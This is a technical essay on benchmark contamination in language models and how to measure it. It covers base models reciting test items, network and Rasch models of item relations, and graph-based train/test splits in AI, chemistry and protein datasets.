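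The first column matters most here. When an adapter met an unexposed family, its training data already contained 16 other families of the same shape, with their answers. It still did no better than guessing, which would get 25%. Singh had balanced the answers so that, among those 16, each of the four positions in the ranked list of values was right exactly four times. A model that learned everything there was to learn from the siblings would still give each option a probability of 4/16, or 25%. In terms of the match condition,

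P(answer | task, siblings in training) = P(answer | task) = 1/4.

A shared form therefore leaks only if it carries information about the answer. The siblings in *LeakScale* were designed to carry none, so the result is more a check that the design works than a surprising finding about the models. In MuSR, a model can learn a method from the siblings that gives the answer. Most real benchmarks probably lie between the two. Singh's software only let the models pick one of the four options, which rules out another way a shared format might help, by showing a model how to present its answers when it doesn't yet know.

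The size of Singh's effects is a poor guide to the effects of ordinary contamination. Each exposed answer appeared 64 times in training, yet the best adapter got only 36% of its exposed families right. Singh applied the adapters at 28% to 44% of full strength, and other settings would presumably have given different results. Each adapter was also trained only once, so the published margins of error don't include variation between runs. Singh presents the figures as effects of this particular kind of exposure in these models.

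Together the experiments show how much of the gain a comparison of seen and unseen items can detect:

| Experiment | Gain on items in the training data (points) | Gap between seen and unseen items (points) |
|---|---|---|
| *LeakScale*, Gemma on SQL | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 16.6 | 14.2 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 11.5 | 5.0 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates at the smaller dose, Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 | 2.9 |
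| MuSR, exact copies in the first experiment | 21.9 | 0.6 |

The gap equals the gain when training on one item teaches nothing about the others. The more the items share that helps to answer them, the more the gap understates the gain. A simple comparison is therefore least reliable as a test for leakage on benchmarks whose items are most closely related. A split should also separate items that can be answered in the same way, which may not be the items that look most alike.

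### Models that recite the test

Researchers seldom know what a commercial model was trained on, but the output of some models reveals it. A base model has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. To test one, researchers usually show it a few solved examples and then a new question, and stop it after the answer. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead let four base models keep writing after the answer. Some wrote out the next items of the test set, in order and with the right answers, although none of these items was in the prompt.

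Qin and colleagues ran this check on 20 benchmarks. They counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the question, any options and the reference answer exactly, ignoring spacing and capitalization. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a recent model from Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, including the original's misspelling of "example". It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. After one OpenBookQA question, it generated 15 more, and 14 were complete matches, which coincidence can't explain.

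They then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval items recited (%) | Average score on the 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. But the new average penalizes recitation and estimates ability poorly, because it counts every leaked item as one the model couldn't have solved by itself. On HumanEval, ERNIE recited 158 of the 164 problems and solved the other six. Its score falls from 100% to 3.7%, the highest possible when the 158 count as failures.

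Comparing the recited items with the rest is more informative, and the published scores make this possible. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, ERNIE got 118 of its 155 recited items right (76%) and 147 of the other 293 (50%). The other three models score between 48% and 51% on the whole of GPQA, so ERNIE's lead there seems to come from the questions it can recite. But the recited questions may also have been easier.

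On OpenBookQA, the same calculation gives 98.8% for recited items and 97.3% for the others. This small gap doesn't show that the leak was harmless. Qin and colleagues note that an item without a match may still have been in the training data, so the other 73 questions may have leaked too. Even if they didn't, the MuSR experiments show that training on part of a benchmark can raise scores on the rest.

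The strict rule for matches also misses some obvious relatives. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval, with more tests and its own reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but it reproduced both the question and the reference solution for only 6.1%. Its adjusted score is therefore 78.7% on HumanEval+ and 3.7% on HumanEval, although the problems are practically the same. If a match on the question alone counts as a leak, ERNIE's HumanEval+ score falls to 1.2%, and its average over all benchmarks falls from 68.6 to 60.9.

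### Modified tasks and twin sentences

Developers can also tune a model to the style of a benchmark without training on its items. One way to check for this is to change familiar items slightly and see whether the score drops. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 software engineering tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and updated the tests to match. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

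The drops are consistent with a model relying on knowledge of the original tasks, but they would also occur if the changes made the tasks harder. Testing a model known never to have been exposed to DeepSWE would distinguish these explanations, but the comparison didn't include one. There is more specific evidence of leakage for Kimi-K3.1-Pro. On 9 of 63 tasks from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, its output included rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions or anything it had read while working. The same happened on one task with its predecessor.

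Relations between items can also produce false alarms. WinoGrande consists of sentences in which the reader must work out who a blank refers to, and most come in pairs. In one sentence, Sarah is a much better surgeon than Maria, so "___" always gets the easier cases, and the answer is Maria. Its twin changes "easier" to "harder", which makes the answer Sarah. A model given one twin in its prompt can write the other without having seen it before.

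All four base models "recited" between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, even the two with few matches on other benchmarks. Qin and colleagues rightly say that these matches aren't evidence of leakage, but they still count the items as wrong in their adjusted averages. This accounts for more than a third of the points that DeepSeek and Hy3 lose. Otherwise, each would lose a little under one point, instead of 1.5 for DeepSeek and 1.3 for Hy3.

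The twins also show that a close relative in the training data doesn't always raise a score. Copying the answer to the most similar training question worked well on Natural Questions, where close matches usually had the same answer. On WinoGrande, copying would give the wrong answer whenever the most similar training sentence is the test sentence's twin.

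## Three ways to describe a benchmark as a network

Comparing seen items with unseen ones treats items as either related or unrelated, whereas a network can also show how they are related. The three networks described here are reconstructions from network statistics, test theory and research on contamination, not established methods for finding leakage.

| Nodes | Meaning of a tie | What the researcher wants to predict | Closest established model |
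|---|---|---|---|
| Items | The two items share a template, author or source | Whether a language model solves each item | Autologistic actor attribute model |
| Language models and items | The language model solves the item | Missing results | Rasch model, with extra terms for templates |
| Items and training documents | The document copies, paraphrases or underlies the item | The effect of a tie, or whether the tie exists | None that fits closely |

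### Items as nodes, shared origins as ties

In the earlier benchmark of 100 templates with five items each, every item is a node, and a tie joins any two items from the same template. The researcher already knows these ties from the benchmark's records, but doesn't know whether a particular language model will solve each item, which is a fact about the node. An ERGM fitted to this network would not help, because it would predict which items share a template.

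The autologistic actor attribute model (ALAAM) takes the ties as given and predicts an outcome for each node. Stivala, Wang and Lomi (2024), in *ALAAMEE*, describe it as a variant of the ERGM for studying social influence. It could be used to ask, for example, whether pupils are more likely to smoke if their friends do. Its formula is

P(Y = y | X = x) = exp(θ₁z₁(y, x, w) + … + θₚzₚ(y, x, w)) / κ(θ).

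Here x is the fixed network, y is a list of yes-or-no outcomes, one per node, and w contains other recorded facts about the nodes. Each z is a count with a weight θ, as in an ERGM, but κ(θ) is the sum of the numerators for all possible lists of outcomes instead of all possible networks.

A simple version needs only two counts, which are the number of solved items, whose parameter is called density, and the number of tied pairs in which both items are solved, whose parameter is called contagion. *Bayesian Analysis of Social Influence* (2020) notes that the model reduces to ordinary logistic regression if no count links the outcomes of different nodes.

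Suppose a template has just two items, A and B, with a density parameter of −1 and a contagion parameter of 2:

| Items solved | Numerator |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| A only | e⁻¹ = 0.368 |
| B only | e⁻¹ = 0.368 |
| Both | e⁻²⁺² = 1 |

The numerators add up to 2.736. If the language model solved B, the log-odds that it solves A are −1 + 2 = 1, so the probability is 0.73. If it failed B, the probability is 0.27. If B's result is hidden too, the probability is (0.368 + 1) / 2.736 = 0.50.

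Deleting B from the network would give 0.27, because only the density parameter would be left. Yin and colleagues' reason for hiding values instead of deleting variables therefore applies to the ALAAM as well. The difference between their hold-outs also applies, because hiding scattered results usually leaves some siblings visible, while hiding a whole template leaves none.

Like the ERGM, the ALAAM also tends to concentrate probability on extreme cases. With the same two parameters and five siblings all tied to each other, the language model has a 99.5% probability of solving all five. *Overcoming near-degeneracy in the autologistic actor attribute model* (2023) addresses this problem, and Stivala and colleagues' software includes a geometrically weighted count that resembles GWESP. A researcher with large templates would probably need something similar.

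"Contagion" is a misleading name here, since solving one item doesn't cause a language model to solve another. Stivala and colleagues stress that ALAAM parameters show only correlation, even when the network is made up of people. A language model may solve sibling items together because of leakage, meaning that it trained on a related item, but also because the template is easy or because the model is good at that kind of problem.

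A researcher could add a term for the number of siblings in the training data, so that the log-odds become

density + contagion × (siblings solved) + exposure × (siblings in training).

This approach does not cleanly separate leakage from shared difficulty. In the MuSR experiments, training on some mysteries raised scores on all of them. Training would then be part of the reason the siblings were solved, and the contagion term would include some of the effect that the exposure term should measure.

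### Language models and items as two sides of a network

Stivala and colleagues mention that an ALAAM can be rewritten as an ERGM by adding one node to the network and tying it to each person who has the outcome. In a benchmark, the added node is the language model, and it is tied to each item it solves. Adding a node for every other language model gives a bipartite network, in which ties run only between models and items. *Mapping unobserved item-respondent interactions* (2020) describes ordinary test results this way, with people on one side, questions on the other, and a tie for each correct answer.

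The simplest useful ERGM for such a network counts only each node's ties. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2017), in *Affiliation networks with an increasing degree sequence*, work it out for people and the events they attend. In benchmark terms, let xₘᵢ be 1 if language model m solves item i and 0 otherwise. Let dₘ be the number of items that m solves, and bᵢ the number of language models that solve i. The numerator is

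exp(Σₘ αₘdₘ + Σᵢ βᵢbᵢ).

Each success adds one to a dₘ and one to a bᵢ, so this equals

exp(Σₘ Σᵢ (αₘ + βᵢ)xₘᵢ),

which is a product with one factor for each pair of language model and item. The results are therefore independent once the parameters are known, and

P(m solves i) = exp(αₘ + βᵢ) / (1 + exp(αₘ + βᵢ)).

If we call αₘ the language model's ability and −βᵢ the item's difficulty, this is the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960 for psychological and educational tests. The log-odds of success are ability minus difficulty. A language model with an ability of 1 solves an item with a difficulty of 0 with probability 0.73, and an item with a difficulty of 2 with probability 0.27. The Rasch model is also the two-sided version of the β-model described earlier, so hiding a result is equivalent to deleting it.

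A Rasch model gives two language models with the same total score the same ability estimate, whichever items they solved. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. A version of Phi solved 3,253 of the 5,761 items and a version of DeepSeek solved 3,239. A Rasch model would give them almost the same chance as each other of solving each item, yet exactly one of the two was right on 2,158 items.

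### What templates add

The Rasch model assumes that, given ability and difficulty, success on one item carries no information about success on another. Test theorists call a violation of this assumption local item dependence. The classic case is a testlet, a set of questions about the same reading passage. Someone who misreads the passage may get them all wrong. A common remedy adds an effect γ for each combination of test taker and testlet:

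log-odds = ability − difficulty + γ.

We can treat items from one template as a testlet. Suppose a language model's ability equals the difficulty of all five items in a template, and γ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Before seeing any results, we should give the model a 0.50 probability of solving each item. If it solves one, the probability that it solves another rises to 0.61. If it solves four, the probability that it solves the fifth is 0.72.

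An ERGM would use a count instead. Two items can't be tied to each other in a bipartite network, so *Modeling Homophily in Exponential-Family Random Graph Models for Bipartite Networks* (2023) counts two-paths between nodes of the same category. Here, a two-path runs from an item to a language model that solved it, then to a sibling item that the same language model solved. The number of these two-paths is the ALAAM's contagion count summed over all the language models.

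The choice between γ and the two-path count affects how a researcher can split the data. Results on siblings are independent once γ is known, much like ties in a block model once the communities are known, so ordinary cross-validation of single results is valid. With the two-path count, results depend on each other directly, so a researcher should hide values as HOPE does.

It also matters whether the template's effect differs between language models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) gives each cluster of questions one effect that applies equally to every language model. That allows for a template that is hard for all of them. But if only one language model trained on the template, its advantage would appear in γ, and an analysis with only the common effect would leave it in the unexplained remainder. A high γ doesn't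 prove leakage, since the language model may just be good at that kind of item.

### Hiding a result, an item or a template

In the bipartite network, the three obvious hold-outs ask different questions:

| What the researcher hides | Question | Evidence still available |
|---|---|---|
| One result | Will this language model solve an item that others have tried? | Its results on siblings, and other language models' results on the item |
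| All results on one item | How hard is a new item from a familiar template? | Results on siblings, and the item's text |
| All results on one template | How hard are items of an unfamiliar kind? | The text, and results on other templates |

A plain Rasch model can only answer the first question, because it can't estimate the difficulty of an item that nobody has tried. To go further, researchers predict the difficulty from features of the item. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents, which are language models combined with software that lets them act. It runs separate tests for hidden results, new tasks, new agents and whole new benchmarks. The test on new tasks is for a designer who has already run agents on part of a benchmark, and the test on new benchmarks is for one who has only a draft.

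All of these tests measure how well a statistical model predicts the language models' results, not how capable the language models are; for example, a language model that fails every item is perfectly predictable.

Forecasts are accurate when only individual results are hidden. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected results from 172 language models on 217,268 questions and hid a random 20%. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. Their Rasch model scored 0.83 on the hidden results and 0.85 on those used to fit it. Most of this accuracy came from knowing which questions are hard, which could be estimated from other language models' answers to the same questions.

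Luo and colleagues extended the Rasch model by placing each language model and each item on a two-dimensional map. The greater the distance between them, the lower the log-odds of success. Using results from 100 language models, they hid 57,400 of 576,100 results in each of ten rounds. Adding the map improved the forecasts every time, even though the comparison model already included an effect for each language model on each combination of task and correct answer. For a typical hidden result, the probability assigned to the actual outcome rose from about 0.70 to 0.72. Luo and colleagues limit this finding to the same language models and items, and hiding scattered results does not test forecasts for new ones.

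Hiding larger groups makes forecasting harder, as Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, found with 15 language models and 16,108 items. They compared three ways of forecasting success. One used ratings of each item on 19 scales, such as how much logical reasoning it demands. Another fine-tuned a language model on the text of the questions, and the last used an average of standard word vectors. The average AUCs were:

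| Basis of the forecast | Random items hidden | Whole tasks hidden | Whole benchmarks hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The word vectors predict almost as well as the ratings on random items, but no better than guessing on a new benchmark. The teenagers' clustering model showed a similar drop when whole nodes were hidden. The vectors probably do well on random items partly because they reveal which benchmark an item comes from, and so how hard its neighbours were. The ratings lose less accuracy on a new benchmark, much like the lawyers' covariates. Zhou and colleagues attribute the ratings' loss to their 20 benchmarks covering the possible combinations of demands unevenly, so that a new benchmark often contains combinations that are rare in the training data.

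A high AUC is also possible with very little information about items. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) gathered results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.715, because some agents are better than others. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty raised the AUC to 0.806, although this doesn't distinguish between tasks within a benchmark.

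They therefore checked whether their forecasts ranked tasks correctly within each benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.40 for new tasks and 0.23 for tasks from a benchmark left out of training. Predicting a task's difficulty from its text is evidently still hard, and much harder without results from related tasks.

### Items and training documents

A table of results can't reveal leakage that all the language models share. If they all trained on a web page containing an item's answer, they will all tend to solve it, and its fitted difficulty in a Rasch model will be low. Krsteski and Meyer acknowledge that their fitted difficulties may partly reflect familiarity, and suggest looking more closely at tasks that are much easier than their text would predict. Truong and colleagues propose that difficulty may measure how far a question lies from the pretraining text, but leave this untested.

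To represent such leakage, the network has to include the training documents. A tie could mean that a document contains a copy of the item, a semantic duplicate, the source passage behind it or a worked solution to a sibling. These ties need labels because their effects differ. A copy without the answer may help little, and a WinoGrande twin points to the wrong answer.

If the training data are open, a researcher can search for the ties, as Spiesberger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. An ALAAM with a term for each kind of tie would then be a natural starting point for estimating how much each kind raises the chance of success. It would still need to control for difficulty, since easy and popular questions probably have more related material online.

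If the training data are secret, the ties between items and documents are unknown. This is the only case where the researcher wants to predict ties, as in an ERGM. But an ERGM is fitted to the visible part of a network, and here there may be no visible ties.

Researchers then have to infer ties from behaviour. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six language models on 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The language models had to restore either a hidden word of the question or a hidden wrong option. A question counted as contaminated if the language model recovered the exact word or at least half of the option.

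The hidden wrong option is the better test, although some wrong options are easy to guess, such as the missing number in 10, 20, 30. The paper puts the chance of guessing the hidden word at about 0.002%, which assumes a random draw from the vocabulary. Language models learn to predict words from context, so the real chance is far higher. A tie inferred from how well a language model handles a question is also weak evidence about why the model answers it correctly, because the reasoning may be circular.

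### Where the comparison with HOPE breaks down

HOPE's predictions use the actual values of visible neighbours, but a language model usually receives only the question. Anything it learned from relatives during training is in its weights, mixed with everything else it learned. Hiding a value won't remove that influence, so the researcher would have to retrain the model without the relatives, which takes far more compute than refitting an ERGM.

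The exception is a prompt that contains solved examples. These are visible neighbours in nearly the same sense as in HOPE, and a researcher can swap a sibling for an unrelated example with little effort. This only measures the effect of relatives in the prompt, though, and training on them may have a different effect.

Influence also runs in one direction, unlike in an ERGM with triangles. Training documents can affect how well a language model does on test items, but the items don't affect each other if the model answers each one separately with the same weights. The contagion term in an ALAAM then only describes which items the model solves together.

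Another difference is the effect of deleting a hidden variable, which HOPE keeps in the model. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of a hidden variable is a question that appears in the training data without its answer, and leaving out the question too corresponds to deleting the variable. Deleting the variable would be a mistake for an ERGM with triangles. Leaving out the question isn't the same mistake, because a language model can assign probabilities to the possible answers to any question, including one that wasn't in its training data.

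The two tests measure different things. A famous open problem in mathematics may appear in thousands of training documents, along with partial results and failed attempts, but without a solution. It is a fair test of whether a language model can solve well-known open problems. To test how the model handles unfamiliar questions, the researcher has to leave the question as well as the answer out of the training data.

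The largest difference may be where the ties come from. The teenagers reported their own friendships, but in a benchmark the researcher decides what counts as a relation and how close two items must be to count as related. Survey researchers make similar choices when they word a question about friendship, but they don't usually decide which pairs of people are friends.

Luo and colleagues' map shows that a sensible way of grouping items can easily miss the relation that matters. The 250 items of one BBH task, Web of Lies, form two groups on the map, according to whether the right answer is "yes" or "no", though a researcher would naturally put them all in one. A language model called BgGPT solved all 122 "yes" items and none of the 128 "no" items, as if it always answered "yes". Another, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse.

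The strength of this relation depends on how the test is scored. In a separate experiment on four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues gave language models the same multiple-choice prompts and scored them in two ways, by comparing the probabilities of the option letters and by comparing the probabilities of the options' full text. Items with the same correct option were closer together on the map when scored by letter. Two researchers could therefore find different relations between the same items, even with the same language models.

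## Building a split that keeps related items together

When items are related in more than one way, a researcher can use a relation graph to decide which ones to keep together. Each node is an item, and an edge joins two items if they share something the researcher counts as a relation.

### The procedure on ten items

Most published methods are variations on five steps:

1. Choose the relations, such as a shared template or a shared author.
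2. Draw the graph, with an edge for every related pair.
3. Find the connected components. Two items are in the same component if a chain of edges leads from one to the other.
4. Put each component entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data.
5. For every test item, find its closest relative in the training data and check that it isn't too close.

The last step is needed because step 4 may not guarantee the result. The graph may lack some edges, and researchers often have to cut others to break up a large component.

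Suppose ten items come from four templates: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 7} and {8, 9, 10}. If templates are the only relation, the graph has four components, and the researcher can hold out {8, 9, 10} and train on the other seven. Now suppose one person wrote items 3 and 4, another wrote 5 and 6, and a third wrote 7 and 8. Shared authorship adds three edges that link the templates into a chain. All ten items then form one component, so step 4 allows no split.

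The researcher can still hold out {8, 9, 10} by dropping item 7, because the only edge between those three items and the rest is the one from 8 to 7. Other choices cost more or less:

| Held out | Dropped | Left for training | Test items with a direct relative in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10 | None | 7 items | 1 (item 8) |
| 8, 9, 10 | 7 | 6 items | None |
| 9, 10 | 8 | 7 items | None |
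| 4, 5 | 3, 6 | 6 items | None |

Holding out a template from the middle of the chain loses two items and gives a smaller test set, so it helps to look at the graph before choosing which template to hold out.

Dropping item 7 removes only direct relatives, so item 6 stays in training, two steps away from item 8. This is harmless if only a shared template or author helps a model, because items 6 and 8 share neither. But it may inflate the test score if the edges are rough signs of something all ten items share, such as the habits of a small team of writers.

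### When one component contains nearly everything

Chains like this are common in real data. *Lo-Hi* (Steshin, 2023) built a graph of molecules for drug discovery, linking any two whose structures were similar enough, and about 95% of the molecules fell into a single component. *E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) first grouped photographs of data-centre hardware by joining them through chains of near-matches, which put 76,558 product shots on white backgrounds into one group.

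They solved this by forbidding chains. A photograph now joins a group only if it closely resembles the photograph at the group's centre, meaning their 64-bit fingerprints differ in at most six bits. The largest group fell to 943 photographs. Some leakage remains, because two very similar photographs can have different centres and so end up on different sides of the split.

*GraphPart*, a tool for biological sequences, stops merging groups once the result would be larger than one fold, then moves or removes sequences until no pair in different folds is too similar. A cruder option is to keep one representative of each group and delete the rest. Ferrer Florensa, Almagro Armenteros and colleagues (2024) warn in *SpanSeq* that this may leave too little data for training and that the choice of representatives can introduce bias.

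Community detection divides a component into communities, which are sets of nodes with many edges among themselves and few to other nodes. *Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) uses the Leiden algorithm to find communities and assigns each whole community to training or test. Some edges still cross between training and test, so *Refnd* can also remove every training item that has an edge to a test item, as with item 7 above.

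The communities may not match the groups a person would draw. A common measure, modularity, compares the number of edges inside each group with the number expected by chance. For the ten items, modularity is highest for the grouping {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6, 7} and {8, 9, 10}. This grouping merges the two middle templates because the author edge between 5 and 6 counts as much as an edge within a template. A researcher who thinks templates matter more than authors would need to give template edges more weight.

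Steshin's method instead asks for the smallest set of items to drop. Let yᵤ(i) be 1 if item u is in part i and 0 if it isn't. The method maximises the number of items kept, subject to

yᵤ(i) + yᵥ(j) ≤ 1 for every edge between u and v and any two different parts i and j.

This prevents related items from being placed in different parts. Two further constraints limit each item to at most one part and set a minimum size for each part. Any item not assigned to a part is dropped. With minimum sizes of six and three, the best solution for the ten items drops one, such as item 7.

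For a 90:10 split of two real datasets, splitting first and then discarding items too similar to the other side removed 17.0% of one dataset and 14.2% of the other. Steshin's method removed 1.5% and 3.8%. The exact calculation worked for about 100 molecules but was too slow for 6,000, so Steshin grouped similar molecules and treated each group as a single node, which means the result may not be the true minimum. Even with grouping, computing time remains a limit, and *De Novo Structure Prediction from Tandem Mass Spectra*, a review, calls the method intractable above 50,000 molecules.

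Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, take the opposite approach to the trade-off. Their software keeps every item and minimises

L = Σ sim(x, x′), summed over all pairs of items on different sides of the split,

where sim is any measure of similarity. If sim is 1 for related pairs and 0 for all others, L is simply the number of edges that the split cuts. Holding out {8, 9, 10} cuts one of the eleven edges, while three items picked at random would cut about five on average. Joeres and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no fast method is known for solving every large case. Their software therefore sorts the data into clusters first and then finds a good division of the clusters. In their test, about 50 clusters were already enough for a good split, and more than 150 brought no improvement.

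However, L can hide an exact duplicate, because a hundred pairs with a similarity of 0.01 add as much to the sum as one duplicate does. An older measure, which averages each test item's similarity to its closest training item, would expose the duplicate. Joeres and colleagues object that it counts only the largest leak for each test item. Since each measure misses something, it makes sense to calculate both.

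Splitting the data this way loses nothing if each example is a single object, but it loses some examples if each one is a pair, such as a drug and a protein. When the drug is on the training side and the protein is on the test side, the software has to discard the pair. A question written from two source documents would also have to be discarded if the documents were on opposite sides.

Keeping groups whole can also make the mix of items differ between the training and test parts. The training forms in *FormStruct-Bench* have one to eight regions, but the test forms have only four to six, so the test can't measure how models handle very simple or very complicated forms. DataSAIL lets the user require a similar mix of classes in both parts, which helps if there are enough groups to choose from.

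### What a stricter split did to a peptide model

Lavertu and colleagues tested their method on 11,059 peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The task was to predict how much of each peptide it takes to stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. A pretrained protein model turned each peptide into 960 numbers, and two simple predictors, a linear model and a small neural network, used those numbers as input.

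They compared a random split, a split by clusters from the widely used program MMseqs2, and their own graph split. The last two used the same threshold, which counted peptides as related if at least half of their sequences matched. The graph split drops some data, so they shrank the other training sets to the same size. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured potency, averaged over ten repetitions:

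| Predictor | Random split | Clustered split | Graph split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.599 | 0.553 | 0.516 |
| Neural network | 0.664 | 0.575 | 0.505 |
| Lead of the neural network | 0.065 | 0.022 | −0.011 |

A researcher would choose the neural network based on a random split but would have no reason to based on the graph split, where the difference between the models is much smaller than the standard deviation across repetitions (nearly 0.04).

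The two careful splits differ because MMseqs2 takes shortcuts to save time and sometimes puts very similar sequences into different clusters. Lavertu and colleagues found this in step 5 of the procedure, when they looked up the closest training relative of each test peptide. In the clustered split, many test peptides had a relative above the similarity threshold. In the graph split only a few did, because its own approximate search had missed those relatives.

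It is less certain that leakage explains the neural network's whole lead. In one random split, 231 test peptides had no training relative above the threshold. The network still led on these, with a correlation of 0.498 against 0.448. With so few peptides, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, so the lead could be due to chance or to a small real advantage.

The graph split also removed roughly a fifth of the data, leaving about 8,870 peptides on average across the training, validation and test sets. Lavertu and colleagues nevertheless call the number of removed items small. Their theoretical argument supports keeping whole components together, because a component should correspond to a family of peptides with a common origin. Splitting by community instead allows members of one family to be on both sides, as long as they aren't direct neighbours in the graph.

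### Choosing the wrong relation

A split can follow every step and still fail if the edges represent the wrong relation. *Revealing Data Leakage in Protein Interaction Benchmarks* (2024) gives a clear case. The study concerns models that predict how two proteins bind, for which the shape of the surfaces where they touch matters most. It took five samples of about 50,000 interactions from a public database, split each 90:10 in four ways, and counted the test interactions whose contact surface had a near-duplicate in training:

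| How the split separated the data | Test interactions with a near-duplicate in training |
|---|---|
| By individual interaction | 86% |
| By database entry | 65% |
| By date, with the newest entries for testing | 61% |
| By similarity of protein sequence | 30% |

The sequence split treated proteins as related if at least 30% of their sequences matched, added an edge between proteins that interact, and kept connected components whole. But proteins with quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes. Two complexes in the study have only 26.5% sequence similarity but almost identical contact surfaces.

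Experts had already sorted a smaller dataset of 343 interactions into types, such as an antibody with its target. A split by type left no near-duplicates, compared with 56% for a split by interaction. Many machine-learning researchers had overlooked these types and used simpler identifiers. *Revealing Data Leakage in Protein Interaction Benchmarks* shows that splits by those simpler identifiers fail to separate the data. It doesn't show how wrong the published results are, because it counts near-duplicates without measuring how much they raise scores.

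*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) measures how the choice of split affects scores. Its model predicts which lines of code programmers will remove sooner. The score is the share of pairs of lines that the model puts in the right order, so guessing would give 0.5. With the same model and the same lines, the score was 0.83 when the split kept files whole, and about 0.75 when it kept directories or commits whole. (A commit is a set of changes that a programmer saves together.) A test on later data gave 0.72. One commit can add lines to many files, so a split by file puts some lines that were created under the same circumstances in the training set and others in the test set.

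A split by repository, which keeps each software project together, gave the lowest scores of all. By the match condition, though, it is the right split only for someone who wants predictions about unfamiliar projects.

### Where to set the threshold

Unlike sharing a template, similarity is a matter of degree, so the researcher has to choose how similar two items must be to be joined by an edge. Steshin chose a threshold to suit the test's purpose. A company looking for a new drug wants a molecule different enough from known ones to patent. In an earlier study, 143 experts from drug regulators judged whether pairs of molecules were structurally similar. About half considered a pair dissimilar when its similarity was around 0.4 on a common scale, so Steshin used 0.4. The same benchmark has a separate task for chemists who want to improve a known molecule. Its test molecules are meant to resemble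 training molecules, so a strict split would test the wrong skill.

A similarity threshold chosen for one measure can't be applied unchanged to another. In *Rethinking the Generalization of Drug Target Affinity Prediction Algorithms*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined 873 test molecules from a random split. By the Dice measure, 96% of them had a similarity above 2/3 to at least one training molecule, compared with 88% by Tanimoto and 51% by Sokal. All three measures rank pairs of molecules in the same order and differ only in scale. A pair that scores 0.60 on Tanimoto scores 0.75 on Dice and 0.43 on Sokal.

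They also offer a way to avoid a single threshold. The best of five models had an average error of 0.60 on the whole test set, but 1.30 on the 16 molecules with a Tanimoto similarity below 1/3, which were too few to affect the overall average much. Their method searches for a split with about the same number of test items in each band of similarity, which shows how the error grows as test items become less similar to the training data.

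Deduplication may have no effect if the similarity threshold is too high. In *JavaVulBench*, Szolnoki and Antal (2026) provide a version of their benchmark that removes near-duplicates above a similarity of 0.8 before splitting, but they acknowledge that this version is currently equivalent to the random split. Readers of a paper that describes its data as "deduplicated" should therefore look for the threshold and the number of items removed.

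Lavertu and colleagues recommend setting the threshold so that the test items are about as far from the training data as the items the model will handle in its intended use, much as ecologists match their folds to a map. A company with records of its users' questions and its own training data could do this for a language model, but outsiders usually have neither.

### Recorded and inferred relations in AI benchmarks

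The people who build an AI benchmark could record many relations at little cost. Each record has gaps, however:

| Relation | Where it can be recorded | What the record may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The program that generates the items | Templates based on the same original question |
| Author | The list of who wrote each item | Authors who worked from the same examples |
| Repository | The address of the code behind each task | Code copied from another repository |
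| Source document | The reference for each item | Other documents with the same content |

The first gap caused the leak in Qiu's first split of GSM-Symbolic. The third makes checks on coding benchmarks less reliable. *MindForge* (2026) compared the 562 repositories behind its training data with those behind several coding benchmarks and found five matches, which affected 17 test tasks. For one benchmark it could compare only the names of software packages, because the public data didn't identify the repositories. Comparing repositories by identity also can't find code that someone has copied into a repository with another name.

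There is evidence that such copying matters. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested 580 repositories created in the last three months of 2023, after the reported training cutoffs of three language models. It flagged 68 to 82 per model as probably memorised, which it attributes to new repositories reusing older code and documentation. The paper reports this as about 15%, but its counts work out to 12% to 14%. Some of these will be false alarms, since a well-calibrated test at the paper's significance level of 0.05 would flag about 29 of 580 unseen repositories by chance.

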